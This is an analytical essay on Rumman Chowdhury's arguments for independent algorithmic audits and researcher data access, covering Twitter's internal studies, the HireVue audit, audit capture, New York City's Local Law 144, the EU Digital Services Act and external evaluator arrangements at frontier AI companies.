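# Rumman Chowdhury's case for independent algorithmic audits and researcher data access

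## Why does Chowdhury say companies should not be the only judges of their own algorithms?

An algorithmic audit is a structured examination of whether an automated system works as claimed and whom it harms, with findings that others can rely on. These systems rank social media posts, screen job applicants or power chatbots, and the companies that run them usually hold the data an auditor would need. Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist and social scientist, argues that this leaves too much of the judging to the companies. She wants outsiders to audit the systems, with common standards and a trained profession of auditors, and she wants independent researchers to have a legal right to access the data.

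Chowdhury has spent much of her career working for companies. Chowdhury (2023) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the consulting firm Accenture asked her around 2016 to build a practice in "responsible AI". Her team there built a tool for detecting and reducing bias in businesses' algorithms. She then founded Parity AI, an algorithm-auditing start-up, before Twitter hired her to lead its team for machine-learning ethics, transparency and accountability. She later co-founded Humane Intelligence, which tests AI systems. Two organisations now use that name. According to Humane Intelligence's *Our History & Milestones*, in 2025 she stepped down as chief executive of the nonprofit and formed a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Mala Kumar now runs the nonprofit, as Aspen Digital's *Mala Kumar* confirms, though Berkman Klein Center's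 *Rumman Chowdhury* still gives Chowdhury the old title. Her website, *Independent Evaluation and Governance for Responsible AI*, offers evaluation and advice to organisations and displays the logos of Google DeepMind and Meta, so she has some commercial stake in the market her proposals would enlarge.

### Three kinds of audit

Audits differ in who carries them out and who pays. In an internal audit, the company's own staff examine its system, as Twitter's did in 2021 with the tool that cropped users' photos. In a commissioned audit, the company chooses and pays an outside firm, as HireVue, which sells software for job interviews, did. In an uncommissioned audit, researchers, journalists or campaigners examine the system without a contract with the company. For example, *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021) describes how one Twitter user ran 92 trials of the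 cropping tool on photos of lighter- and darker-skinned people.

People use "third-party audit" inconsistently. Researchers often reserve it for uncommissioned audits and call commissioned ones "second-party", while lawmakers and companies often call a commissioned audit "third-party" or "independent". Chowdhury applies "third party" both to experts whom AI companies invite and to hackers who work without permission.

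The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's 2022 law on online platforms, places its strictest duties on platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU. These platforms must assess their systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms linked to the platform, such as the spread of illegal content or damage to elections, health or fundamental rights. They must also pay for outside audits and, under Article 40, give approved researchers access to some of their data.

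### The June 2023 testimony

Chowdhury made her argument most fully to the House science committee on 22 June 2023. (Her written statement is dated July, but the printed record, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), confirms the June date.) She began from the premise that AI is not inherently neutral, trustworthy or beneficial, and that well-intentioned people can do harm with it, just as malicious people can. If that is right, a company's good intentions don't show that its system is harmless, so somebody has to check.

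Outsiders cannot properly check a closed system because, as Chowdhury puts it, they "can only observe anecdotally". A user who gets a biased result can post a screenshot, but a handful of screenshots cannot establish how often the fault occurs or whom it affects most. To find that out, an examiner needs the company's records, or at least the chance to run the system many times under controlled conditions.

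Chowdhury argues that universities, civil society groups and public bodies exist to inform and protect society, and that a sound system of governance gives power to them as well as to companies. She accepts the companies' reply that they already check themselves and spend heavily on it. "This is true - I was one of those people," she says, adding that her team held itself to the highest ethical standard.

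The rest of Chowdhury's case depends on this claim, but her testimony gives rather little support for it. A difference in mission doesn't by itself show that an internal team will miss problems or keep quiet about them. She comes closer to explaining the risk when she discusses red-teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. She notes that companies have traditionally done this in private and decide for themselves what the public learns. Even a scrupulous team that does excellent work may therefore have no say over whether it is published. This seems to be the stronger argument for her case, because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

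She concludes that outsiders need access, money and legal protection. She expects companies to object to giving access on grounds of intellectual property, security and privacy, but says these concerns have largely been resolved by privacy-enhancing technologies, which let outsiders analyse data without seeing individual records. Outsiders need money because few people have the skills to audit an algorithm, and technology companies often hire those who do. Even the large public red-teaming event she was then helping to organise at the hacker conference DEF CON relied heavily on volunteers and on corporate or nonprofit funding.

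US anti-hacking and copyright law can put people at legal risk for probing a system without its owner's consent. Chowdhury welcomed the Justice Department's policy on when to bring criminal charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law. But the policy doesn't stop companies from suing researchers, which she counts among the greatest risks researchers face, and it doesn't change state laws, which are often even vaguer. She asked Congress to reform civil liability under the act, to extend existing protections for security research explicitly to AI, and to be very cautious about new restrictions on hacking AI.

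Her first two formal recommendations follow directly from this argument. The first is to provide access to AI models for independent research and audit, and the second is to invest in and legally protect independent red-teaming and ethical hacking. The third is a US "Office of Responsible Use of Technology", which would lend staff and expertise to existing regulators and study how AI affects Americans. The fourth is a global body of governments, civil society and companies that would deal only with the biggest cross-border problems and have some enforcement power.

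Chowdhury doesn't say who would decide which outsiders count as trusted. This is a gap because academics can have financial ties to the companies they study, as one of Twitter's own papers illustrates.

### Twitter's studies of itself

Twitter published two substantial examinations of its own algorithms in 2021. Chowdhury wrote neither, though she is thanked as a reviewer in the cropping paper. They are a good test of her argument because they are about as favourable a case for companies examining themselves as one could find.

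The first began in September 2020, when users posted examples in which Twitter's automatic photo previews seemed to favour lighter-skinned people over darker-skinned ones. Others objected that previews centred on women's bodies instead of their faces. The cropping tool used a machine-learning model to give each region of a picture a saliency score, which predicted how much people would look at it. The tool then centred the crop on the highest-scoring point, as far as the frame allowed.

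Yee and colleagues, all three Twitter employees, tested this by placing photos of two people in one image and recording which person the model selected. They compared the results across race and gender using formal measures of fairness, and ran a separate experiment on full-body pictures to investigate the complaint about women's bodies. They found systematic disparities between groups, made worse by a design flaw they call argmax bias. The tool crops to the face with the highest score, even if another face scores only slightly lower. A small but consistent difference in scores between two groups can therefore become a large difference in who appears.

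"Image Cropping on Twitter", a paper by Twitter employees, argues that fairness statistics cannot capture all the harm of a demeaning crop, or the fact that users had no say in how their pictures looked. It recommends that Twitter drop saliency-based cropping altogether. A footnote acknowledges a broad literature on ethics-washing, corporate incentives and power in industry AI ethics, but the paper sets it aside. The omission matters because company employees are worst placed to write about those subjects.

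The second study is *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021). When Twitter introduced a personalised home timeline in 2016, in which an algorithm chooses and orders the posts, it excluded a random 1% of users worldwide. These users kept seeing posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. By the time of the study, this control group included nearly two million daily active accounts. The team compared it with a sample of 4% of the accounts with the personalised timeline.

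For any set of tweets, such as those of one party's legislators, they counted how many users in each group had encountered at least one. Amplification is the proportional difference:

$$\text{amplification} = \frac{R_p / N_p}{R_c / N_c} - 1$$

Here $N_p$ is the number of users in the audience with personalised timelines, and $R_p$ is the number of those users who encountered the tweets. $N_c$ and $R_c$ are the same counts for the control group. If 30 in every 1,000 users with personalised timelines saw the tweets, compared with 20 in every 1,000 control users, amplification is 50%.

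They applied the measure to 3,634 accounts of legislators in seven countries, from 1 April to 15 August 2020. In six of the countries, the algorithm amplified the largest mainstream party of the right significantly more than its counterpart on the left, while in Germany the difference was not significant. The gap was widest in Canada, where amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals, and in the United Kingdom, where it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. Far-left and far-right parties generally got less amplification than moderate ones.

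When the team looked at politicians one by one, however, they found no significant link between party and amplification, so "Twitter's algorithm favours the right" is too simple a summary. The party-level and individual results can both hold because the party figure counts each user once, however many of the party's politicians that user sees. Suppose two parties each have two politicians, and ranking raises every politician's audience from 100 people to 150. If one party's politicians reach separate audiences throughout, its total rises from 200 people to 300. If the other party's politicians start with separate audiences but now reach many of the same people, its total might rise from 200 to only 220.

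The results for US news were also less clear-cut. Using one set of media bias ratings, the team found that the algorithm amplified strongly right-leaning sources slightly more than strongly left-leaning ones, but a second set produced somewhat different results. The team did not establish why the algorithm had these effects. They also warned that their figures probably understate the effect, because users in the control group still saw posts shared by users with personalised feeds.

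Outsiders could test the cropping by uploading pictures to Twitter, as the user with the 92 trials did, but they could not repeat the amplification study, because only Twitter had the control group and the records of what people saw. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, a later outside study, relied on volunteers instead. Among its 51 far-left participants, the algorithm amplified messages from far-left accounts they followed by an estimated 21.8%, but the margin of error ran from 5% to nearly 43%. For right-leaning accounts, the margin included no effect.

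Outside researchers studied questions that Twitter's team had not. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* uses readers' own ratings to compare engagement-based ranking with a newest-first feed. The algorithm amplified tweets hostile to the other political side by 0.24 standard deviations, and the tweets it selected left readers feeling worse about that side. Huszár and colleagues had measured only reach and left hate speech and abusive content for future work.

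An internal team's work provides a fair argument against Chowdhury. The team published findings that embarrassed its employer, recommended that the company abandon a feature, and used an experiment far better than anything available to outsiders. If the aim is good evidence about algorithms, a well-run internal team can produce it.

Later events support her case. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, the company dissolved the ethics team, as Dasgupta (2026) recounts in *World lacks rigorous scientific methods to test AI safety*, an interview with Chowdhury for the Hindustan Times. Outsiders had no right to the data they needed to continue the team's work. They also can't tell whether Twitter had completed other studies and withheld them, so two candid papers are weak evidence of how candid the company was in general.

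Dasgupta also says the amplification study involved independent outside researchers, but according to the paper's disclosure, Moritz Hardt, whose academic post was at the University of California, Berkeley, did the work as a paid Twitter consultant. That doesn't make the findings wrong, but it makes the study an internal audit with academic help, and Twitter held the data throughout.

One company's experience does not show that internal ethics teams usually end this way. A new owner who lost interest could also have ended the work of an outside auditor whom Twitter had invited in. The episode therefore supports a legal right of access more strongly than it supports outside auditors as such.

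### Does governance slow innovation?

One objection to any such legal right is that governance stifles innovation. Audits take time and money, and a company that must wait for one may lose ground to a rival that doesn't have to. The leaders of the 2023 hearing raised a mild version of this objection. Frank Lucas, the Republican chairman, wanted safeguards "without overregulation", and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, thought regulation might be necessary but had to leave room for innovation. The industry's mood has since hardened. In October 2026, venture capitalists and founders in San Francisco were enthusiastic about the White House's hands-off approach, according to KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026).

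Chowdhury calls it a myth that governance stifles innovation. She told the committee that "brakes help you drive faster" because knowing they can stop makes people comfortable at high speed. She said that good governance had led to more innovative products in her years in industry, and that trustworthiness is the real competitive advantage in AI.

Neither side offered much evidence. Chowdhury cited her own experience without naming a product or a study. Lucas cited a Stanford ranking in which nine of the ten universities with the most AI papers were Chinese. That is evidence of strong competition, but it doesn't show that audits would slow American companies down. He also said that progress does not require sacrificing safety, fairness or transparency, so he and Chowdhury disagreed less than their slogans suggest.

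The brake metaphor fits internal controls better than outside audits, because the driver controls the brakes. An outside audit is more like a roadworthiness inspection, which takes up the driver's morning and mostly benefits other people on the road. Inspections can be worth having even if they slow drivers down a little. Chowdhury's case for outside audits doesn't really need the stronger claim that governance pays for itself, and would probably be easier to defend without it.

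### From voluntary commitments to law

In 2023 Chowdhury still cited a voluntary arrangement as a model. Along with the DSA, she praised an announcement that Google DeepMind and OpenAI would give the British government access to their models, and she recommended that the United States match that arrangement.

By February 2026 she was much less patient. Dasgupta interviewed her at the India AI Impact Summit, where the Indian government unveiled another set of voluntary pledges, described in IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*. She called such commitments "lovely PR and great optics", but said that for testing and oversight to last, "it needs to actually be something required by law." By then she had also lost a government post, as she had earlier lost her Twitter team. She had stepped down as US Science Envoy for AI when the Trump administration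 reorganised the office, so her complaint covered political organisations as well as companies.

Governments and companies have kept making voluntary commitments since. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety practices on 29 September 2026. Making such commitments law would answer Chowdhury's complaint only if the law provided for outside scrutiny. A duty to employ an ethics team, for instance, would not have let anyone outside Twitter examine its control group.

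## What makes an audit independent and competent?

### The HireVue audit

Employers such as Walmart and Goldman Sachs use HireVue's software to assess job candidates. Because critics had accused its video-interview algorithms of bias, HireVue hired O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), Cathy O'Neil's firm, to conduct an audit. In January 2021 HireVue announced that it had passed. Its press release quoted ORCAA as finding that the software's predictions "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

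According to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?*, ORCAA's audit of HireVue covered only one hiring test for early-career candidates, not the company's whole evaluation process. ORCAA interviewed HireVue's employees and customers, job candidates and experts on algorithmic fairness, and identified concerns for the company to address. It did not examine the algorithms' code or training data. Interviews can reveal harms that a statistical test would not measure, but they can't establish whether a model scores one group lower than another.

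HireVue denied that the audit was a publicity stunt. Its chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, said that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single use case, and that ORCAA and HireVue had picked one resembling the assessments most candidates take. She said HireVue had not limited the auditors' access. The company also said that its press release stated the audit's scope and that it had made the report public.

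Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) give a different account in *Outsider Oversight*. They say HireVue controlled the scope, handled all public communication of the results and made people sign a nondisclosure agreement before reading the report. Both accounts of access to the report could be true if anyone who signed the agreement could read it. The dispute over scope is harder to settle. O'Neil was best placed to say who had chosen the scope and whether the press release was fair, but she told The Markup that she could not comment on the audit.

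In the same February 2021 article, Chowdhury complained that nobody had agreed on what an audit was. She thought there were only 10 to 20 reputable firms, while plenty of other people were willing to "make a nice looking website and call it a day". She said she had turned down audits when companies demanded to review them before public release.

A refusal like that protects one auditor's reputation but does little else, since the company can hire someone less strict. O'Neil said in an interview for *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field, that clients "simply won't hire me" if she demanded disclosure. Chowdhury's rule would probably have to bind every auditor to change what companies do.

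### How a company captures its auditor

Audit capture happens when an auditor loses independence because the audited company controls the fee, scope, access or publication. Raji and colleagues looked for evidence on each of these four things in fields that have used audits for longer, such as finance, pollution control and food safety. They warn that if the company controls most of the four, a commissioned audit may be "functionally indistinguishable" from an internal one.

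The strongest evidence concerns who pays the auditor. In a two-year randomised trial of environmental audits, auditors were more accurate when they were paid from a common pool than when the audited firm paid them. Vehicle owners tend to stop using emissions-testing stations that fail their cars, which gives the stations a reason to be lenient. Auditors face more pressure when they also sell other services to the firm. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen, for example, earned both consulting and audit fees from the energy company Enron, which overstated its profits by $1.5 billion. Raji and colleagues therefore propose that a regulator or accreditation body assign auditors, or that a central fund pay them.

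A company that controls an audit's scope can steer the auditor away from problems without hiding anything. Pymetrics, another hiring-software company, took part in a "cooperative audit" in which it helped frame the questions. But a scope can also be too broad to be useful. Raji and colleagues suggest that an auditor might ask whether an advertising platform violates particular provisions of the US Fair Housing Act, instead of asking "Is there bias?" They would let an oversight board set the expected scope. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after Enron's collapse to supervise financial auditors.

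They consider lack of access the most serious weakness in AI auditing. A study of audits by the accounting firm PwC found that they missed several major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand. Companies often object that outsiders could leak their secrets. Accreditation partly addresses this concern, because an auditor who sold a client's information to a competitor could lose the credential. Sometimes auditors can also test a system without taking it out of the company. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), for example, tests face-recognition models through an interface, so companies don't have to hand them over.

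A registry would address the problem of publication. Every audit would produce a report, and at least a summary would be open to the public or to people with an approved request. This would have made HireVue's press release easier to check. But mandatory disclosure has drawbacks. One study estimated that complying with US financial-reporting rules cost public companies an average of $2.2 million, and another found that restaurant hygiene grades became inflated and drew inspectors away from worse hazards.

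Most of this evidence comes from fields far from AI, and Raji and colleagues call their survey selective. They also suspect that the remedies depend on one another, so access may matter only if the auditor is independent. The HireVue case also suggests this, because if the company really did offer unlimited access, access alone was not enough to produce a technical audit.

### What auditors themselves support

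*Who Audits the Auditors?* catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations involved in algorithmic auditing, then surveyed 152 people and interviewed 10 leading figures. Of those surveyed, 95% wanted the law to require audits and 82% wanted it to require some disclosure of the results. Those who wanted disclosure split almost evenly between publishing everything, including the audit code, and publishing only key metrics.

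These percentages cover all 152 respondents, only 56 of whom had ever taken part in an audit. People who conduct or study audits can be expected to want more of them, so what the respondents disliked is more informative. When they ranked 13 possible regulations, the lowest three were a central body to oversee AI systems, formal accreditation of auditors, and certification of systems that had passed an audit. Seventy-five respondents ranked accreditation last.

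That complicates the case for the remedies in *Outsider Oversight*, although a board that supervises auditors is different from a central AI regulator. One worry is that accreditation would become a rubber stamp, and another is that it would shut out journalists and community groups, who have carried out some of the most influential uncommissioned audits. The second worry seems fixable, because a law could require accreditation only for the commissioned audits that companies use to show compliance. A journalist testing a public tool doesn't need a credential.

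The survey also suggests that Chowdhury's complaint about standards was fair. Only 7% of auditors said they used a standardised framework and set of tools. Of the 43 asked for a link to their audit process, seven supplied documentation and four linked to results. Even independent and competent auditors can't make companies act on their findings, and 80% of auditors had recommended changes that companies never made.

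### Standards, training and liability

Chowdhury has since said, in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, that a standard should set out the goals an evaluation has to accomplish, rather than tell an evaluator to "run this exact test". For example, one of her clients worried most that an AI system in a car might distract the driver. No benchmark covered this risk, so a fixed list of approved tests would have missed it, and her team had to devise a test.

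Auditors disagree about how detailed the rules for audits should be. In the 2022 survey, 47% of respondents wanted regulation to define explicitly what an audit involves, while 53% preferred standards and guidelines. The evidence from accounting is mixed. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which a Belgian move towards more rule-based procedures reduced auditing errors and made auditors more independent, but they also report that overly detailed standards can encourage box-ticking. If regulation sets only goals and each firm invents its own test, the results are hard to compare. A mixture is probably best, with fixed tests for common questions, such as differences in error rates between groups, and goals for everything else.

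Without standards, Chowdhury works with the client to define what "good" means, which she says happens "a hundred percent of the time." She presents this mainly as a problem of scale, because every job starts from scratch, but it is also a problem of independence. An auditor who agrees the pass mark with the company is doing something close to what Pymetrics' auditors did, even if everyone involved is honest. With an outside standard, neither the auditor nor the company would set the pass mark.

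Chowdhury also says that if some people are to count as experts, "we do have to have something to assess them against". That implies some kind of examination or credential, though she doesn't say who should run it. In *White House Policy on AI*, her December 2023 testimony to a House oversight subcommittee, she had already asked for investment in auditing as part of science and engineering education.

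Research on other kinds of inspection supports training auditors more strongly than credentialing them. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which supply-chain audit teams with more training found significantly more violations. In another, food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code, and a randomised trial showed that training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent. But several studies found that changing accountants' licensing requirements had no meaningful effect on their quality.

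In her 2023 testimony, Chowdhury also proposed a minimum test for high-risk uses of AI in government. An agency would have to determine whether the AI system performs better than an equal investment in improving the current system. It would also need measures of impact, designed with NIST, that capture effectiveness as well as efficiency, and a plan for finding and addressing real-world bias, for instance through red-teaming. She modeled the test on *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 Supreme Court ruling that employers' aptitude tests could be unlawfully discriminatory regardless of the employer's intent.

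The equal-investment requirement is the most interesting of these because an ordinary bias audit doesn't compare a system with other uses of the same money. Suppose an agency could spend $2 million either on software to sort benefit claims or on more caseworkers. The software might treat every group equally but still make more mistakes than the extra caseworkers would. Comparing the two options would identify systems that are fair but not worth having, and it would work best before the agency signs a contract. The comparison is difficult because the agency has to estimate the results of a choice it hasn't made.

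If a system passes an audit and then harms someone, it is mostly unclear whether the auditor, the developer or the organisation using it should be liable. Fathom argues that open-ended liability discourages people from becoming evaluators, and reports that Chowdhury regards legal protection for them as one of the most useful things legislation could provide. Protecting careless work would be a mistake, because auditors who face no liability for it have less reason to be thorough. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes protecting good-faith auditors only if they followed established best practice. That seems the better rule, but it can't work until someone writes down what best practice is.

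### Chowdhury's own position

A legal duty to commission audits would bring customers to Chowdhury's company. Her website displays logos, including Google DeepMind's and Meta's, under the words "Trusted by", with no explanation of which organisations paid her or for what. She also sits on a working group with staff from Microsoft, Adobe and Mastercard, according to Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem*. One of that project's questions for 2026 is how providers can demonstrate their independence.

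Chowdhury told Fathom that "being a purely independent evaluator is nearly impossible" because the ecosystem isn't fully built yet, and she doesn't claim to be an exception. This is candid, but it can also serve as an excuse for anyone selling evaluations in the meantime.

Not all of Chowdhury's proposals benefit her commercially. She has lost work by refusing to let companies review audits, and she could lose more under the stricter remedies. Her website offers both independent evaluation and governance guidance, and a ban on selling other services to audited companies would stop her from providing both to the same client, though nothing on the site shows that she does so now. Her commercial interest is a reason to check her claims about demand and cost, but it barely weakens the case against company control of audits, which rests on evidence from other industries.

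### Assurance levels and the AI companies' agreements

*Frontier AI Auditing* addresses many of the same problems for the companies that build the most capable AI models. Chowdhury is not among its 48 authors. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. They also propose four assurance levels, which describe how much an auditor has had to rely on the company's word.

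The first level matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for all such developers. They set the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At that level, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess its risks more broadly. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything significant.

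A label of this kind would have been useful in the HireVue case, because readers couldn't tell from the word "audited" how deeply ORCAA had looked. Because the levels don't make an auditor independent, Brundage and colleagues also propose disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for lenient auditors, and cooling-off periods for people moving between auditing and industry. They also want accreditation and an "auditor of auditors".

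In the autumn of 2026, two of these companies gave evaluators internal access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. But Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

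OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, naming METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The first three also have staff who co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the limits of its work essential to the deal.

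Critics think OpenAI gives assessors too little access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to its employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

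There is no settled way to fund independent evaluation either, as Anthropic concedes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic has also engaged Accenture, Chowdhury's former employer. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture, though the company says pooled or government funding would be better.

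Both companies' terms would break the rule Chowdhury set for herself in 2021, because a company has to see a report before it can ask for redactions. Her rule may be too strict for this setting. Some details of an advanced model could help an attacker or a competitor, and an evaluator who refused all review would probably never see them. The agreements also improve on HireVue's arrangement in one important way, since the evaluators can speak for themselves and disclose that something is missing.

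Still, a company can leave an auditor's conclusions alone and remove most of the evidence for them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. When the chair of a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, White (2026), accepted that they made METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off.

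Brundage and colleagues would also allow redacted public reports, but would send the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. That would let someone other than the company judge whether a redaction was justified. Anthropic told the committee that it could not provide the unredacted report.

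## Have laws requiring outside audits produced good ones?

In her June 2023 testimony, Chowdhury cited two laws as creating demand for more algorithm auditors than there were. She pointed to Article 34 of the DSA, but the outside audits come under Article 37. Article 34 makes platforms assess their own systemic risks, as Terzis, Veale and Gaumann explain in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024). The other law was New York City's Local Law 144, which she cited as a bill although it had already been enacted. It took effect about two weeks after she spoke, and researchers have since studied the resulting audits in some detail.

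### What New York requires

Local Law 144 applies to employers in New York City that use certain kinds of software to help decide whom to hire or promote. Each year, the employer must have an independent auditor test the software for bias by race and sex. It must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the software. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

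The central calculation is the impact ratio. For software that selects candidates, the auditor works out what proportion of each group the software selected, then divides it by the proportion for the most-selected group:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{group's selection rate}}{\text{highest group's selection rate}}$$

Suppose the software selects 100 of 200 men and 30 of 100 women. The selection rates are 0.50 and 0.30, so the impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. If the software scores candidates instead, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of race and sex.

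Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. It requires an employer with a ratio of 0.60 to publish it, but not to stop using the software. Federal regulators use the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that generally treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. A low ratio can therefore lead to an investigation or a lawsuit under other laws, though it doesn't prove discrimination.

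The ratio also doesn't show whether the software picks good employees, or whether equally qualified men and women get the same result. The audit doesn't have to cover age, disability or pregnancy, and the auditor can omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. For scoring software, the median may be the wrong cutoff. If an employer interviews only the top 5% of candidates, two groups could have equal proportions above the median but very unequal proportions in that top 5%.

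### Few employers publish an audit

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues trained 155 Cornell University students to search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices a few months after the law took effect. The students spent up to half an hour on each site, as a determined job seeker might. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted a report.

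Employers that haven't published an audit report may not be breaking the law. It covers software only if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a product's score slightly less weight than an interview would have no duty to audit it, even if another employer using the same product did. Employers decide for themselves whether they are covered, so an outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, is exempt or doesn't use such software at all. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

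Some employers were probably hiding bad results. Several auditors told researchers in a companion study that clients had paid for audits of software the law covered and then declined to post them. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8, though it may have stopped using the software in New York. An employer's lawyers could reasonably advise against posting an audit, because a published ratio might help someone sue for discrimination. Such a case could cost far more than the city's maximum fine of about $547,500 a year.

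### What the published audits contain

But suppression can't be the whole explanation, because many of the published audits were unflattering. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. Of the 116 they found, in 44 reports, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. In the earlier study, only 9 of 386 ratios were that low. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because each audit contains many ratios and only one has to be low for the audit to count toward the 53%. The samples also differed.

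A bigger problem is that auditors often didn't know applicants' race or sex. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for at least some applicants, and in several, those applicants far outnumbered the rest. Adding 50 people of unknown sex to the earlier example shows how much this can matter. If all 50 were women and the software rejected them, the selection rate for women would fall to 30 out of 150, or 0.20, and their impact ratio to 0.40. If it selected all 50 women instead, their rate would rise to 80 out of 150, or about 0.53. Women would then have the highest selection rate, so their impact ratio would be 1 and the men's would be about 0.94.

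Gerchick and colleagues did the same calculation for the published audits that disclosed how much data was missing. They found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8, depending on which groups the missing applicants belonged to. This is a worst case, because the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%, which is still high enough to make a reassuring audit hard to trust.

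Some audits had little connection with real hiring. The law lets auditors use "test data" if there isn't enough data from actual use, and 16% of the reports used it. In one case, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the audit couldn't reveal anything about the software. The law also lets employers pool their data, so an employer can post an audit that contains little or none of its own. JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies posted audits of HireVue's tools that seem to share some of the same underlying results.

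Auditors applied the formula inconsistently. An impact ratio can't exceed 1 if the auditor divides by the highest rate, yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. One auditor said that tools had "passed" even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

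The shortage of auditors that Chowdhury predicted doesn't seem to have been the main problem. The researchers identified 11 auditors, and three of them, Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI, produced more than half the reports. A few employers may still have been waiting for an auditor, but the law created much less work than the city's size would suggest, because so few employers acknowledged that it applied to them.

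### Who checks that employers comply?

Local Law 144 relies on complaints to alert its enforcer, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, to problems. That is a weak arrangement when job seekers can't tell whether the law covers an employer's software.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (DCI sells Local Law 144 audits, so it would gain from stricter enforcement.) In a December 2025 report, the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

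The department had examined 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's team examined the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), and the department has promised to look for violations more actively.

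More active checking should catch employers that post an incomplete audit or forget the notice, but it may do less about employers that post nothing. To show that the law covers such an employer, the department would need to know how much weight the employer gives the software's output, and Wright and colleagues say the department has no legal power to find out. A broader definition would help more, such as one covering any software that scores or ranks candidates.

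Gerchick and colleagues also propose that employers send every audit to the enforcement agency, which would publish them all in one place and keep the old ones. They noticed employers and auditors replacing the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address, which erased the earlier results. A public archive seems cheap, and it would have saved the researchers hundreds of hours of searching.

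### The DSA and "audit-washing"

Article 37 of the DSA requires the largest platforms and search engines to hire and pay an outside auditor every year to check their compliance, including whether they have properly assessed their systemic risks and done enough about them. The auditor gets access to the platform's internal systems, staff and data. New York's auditors often lack comparable access because most employers rent their software and the vendor holds the training data.

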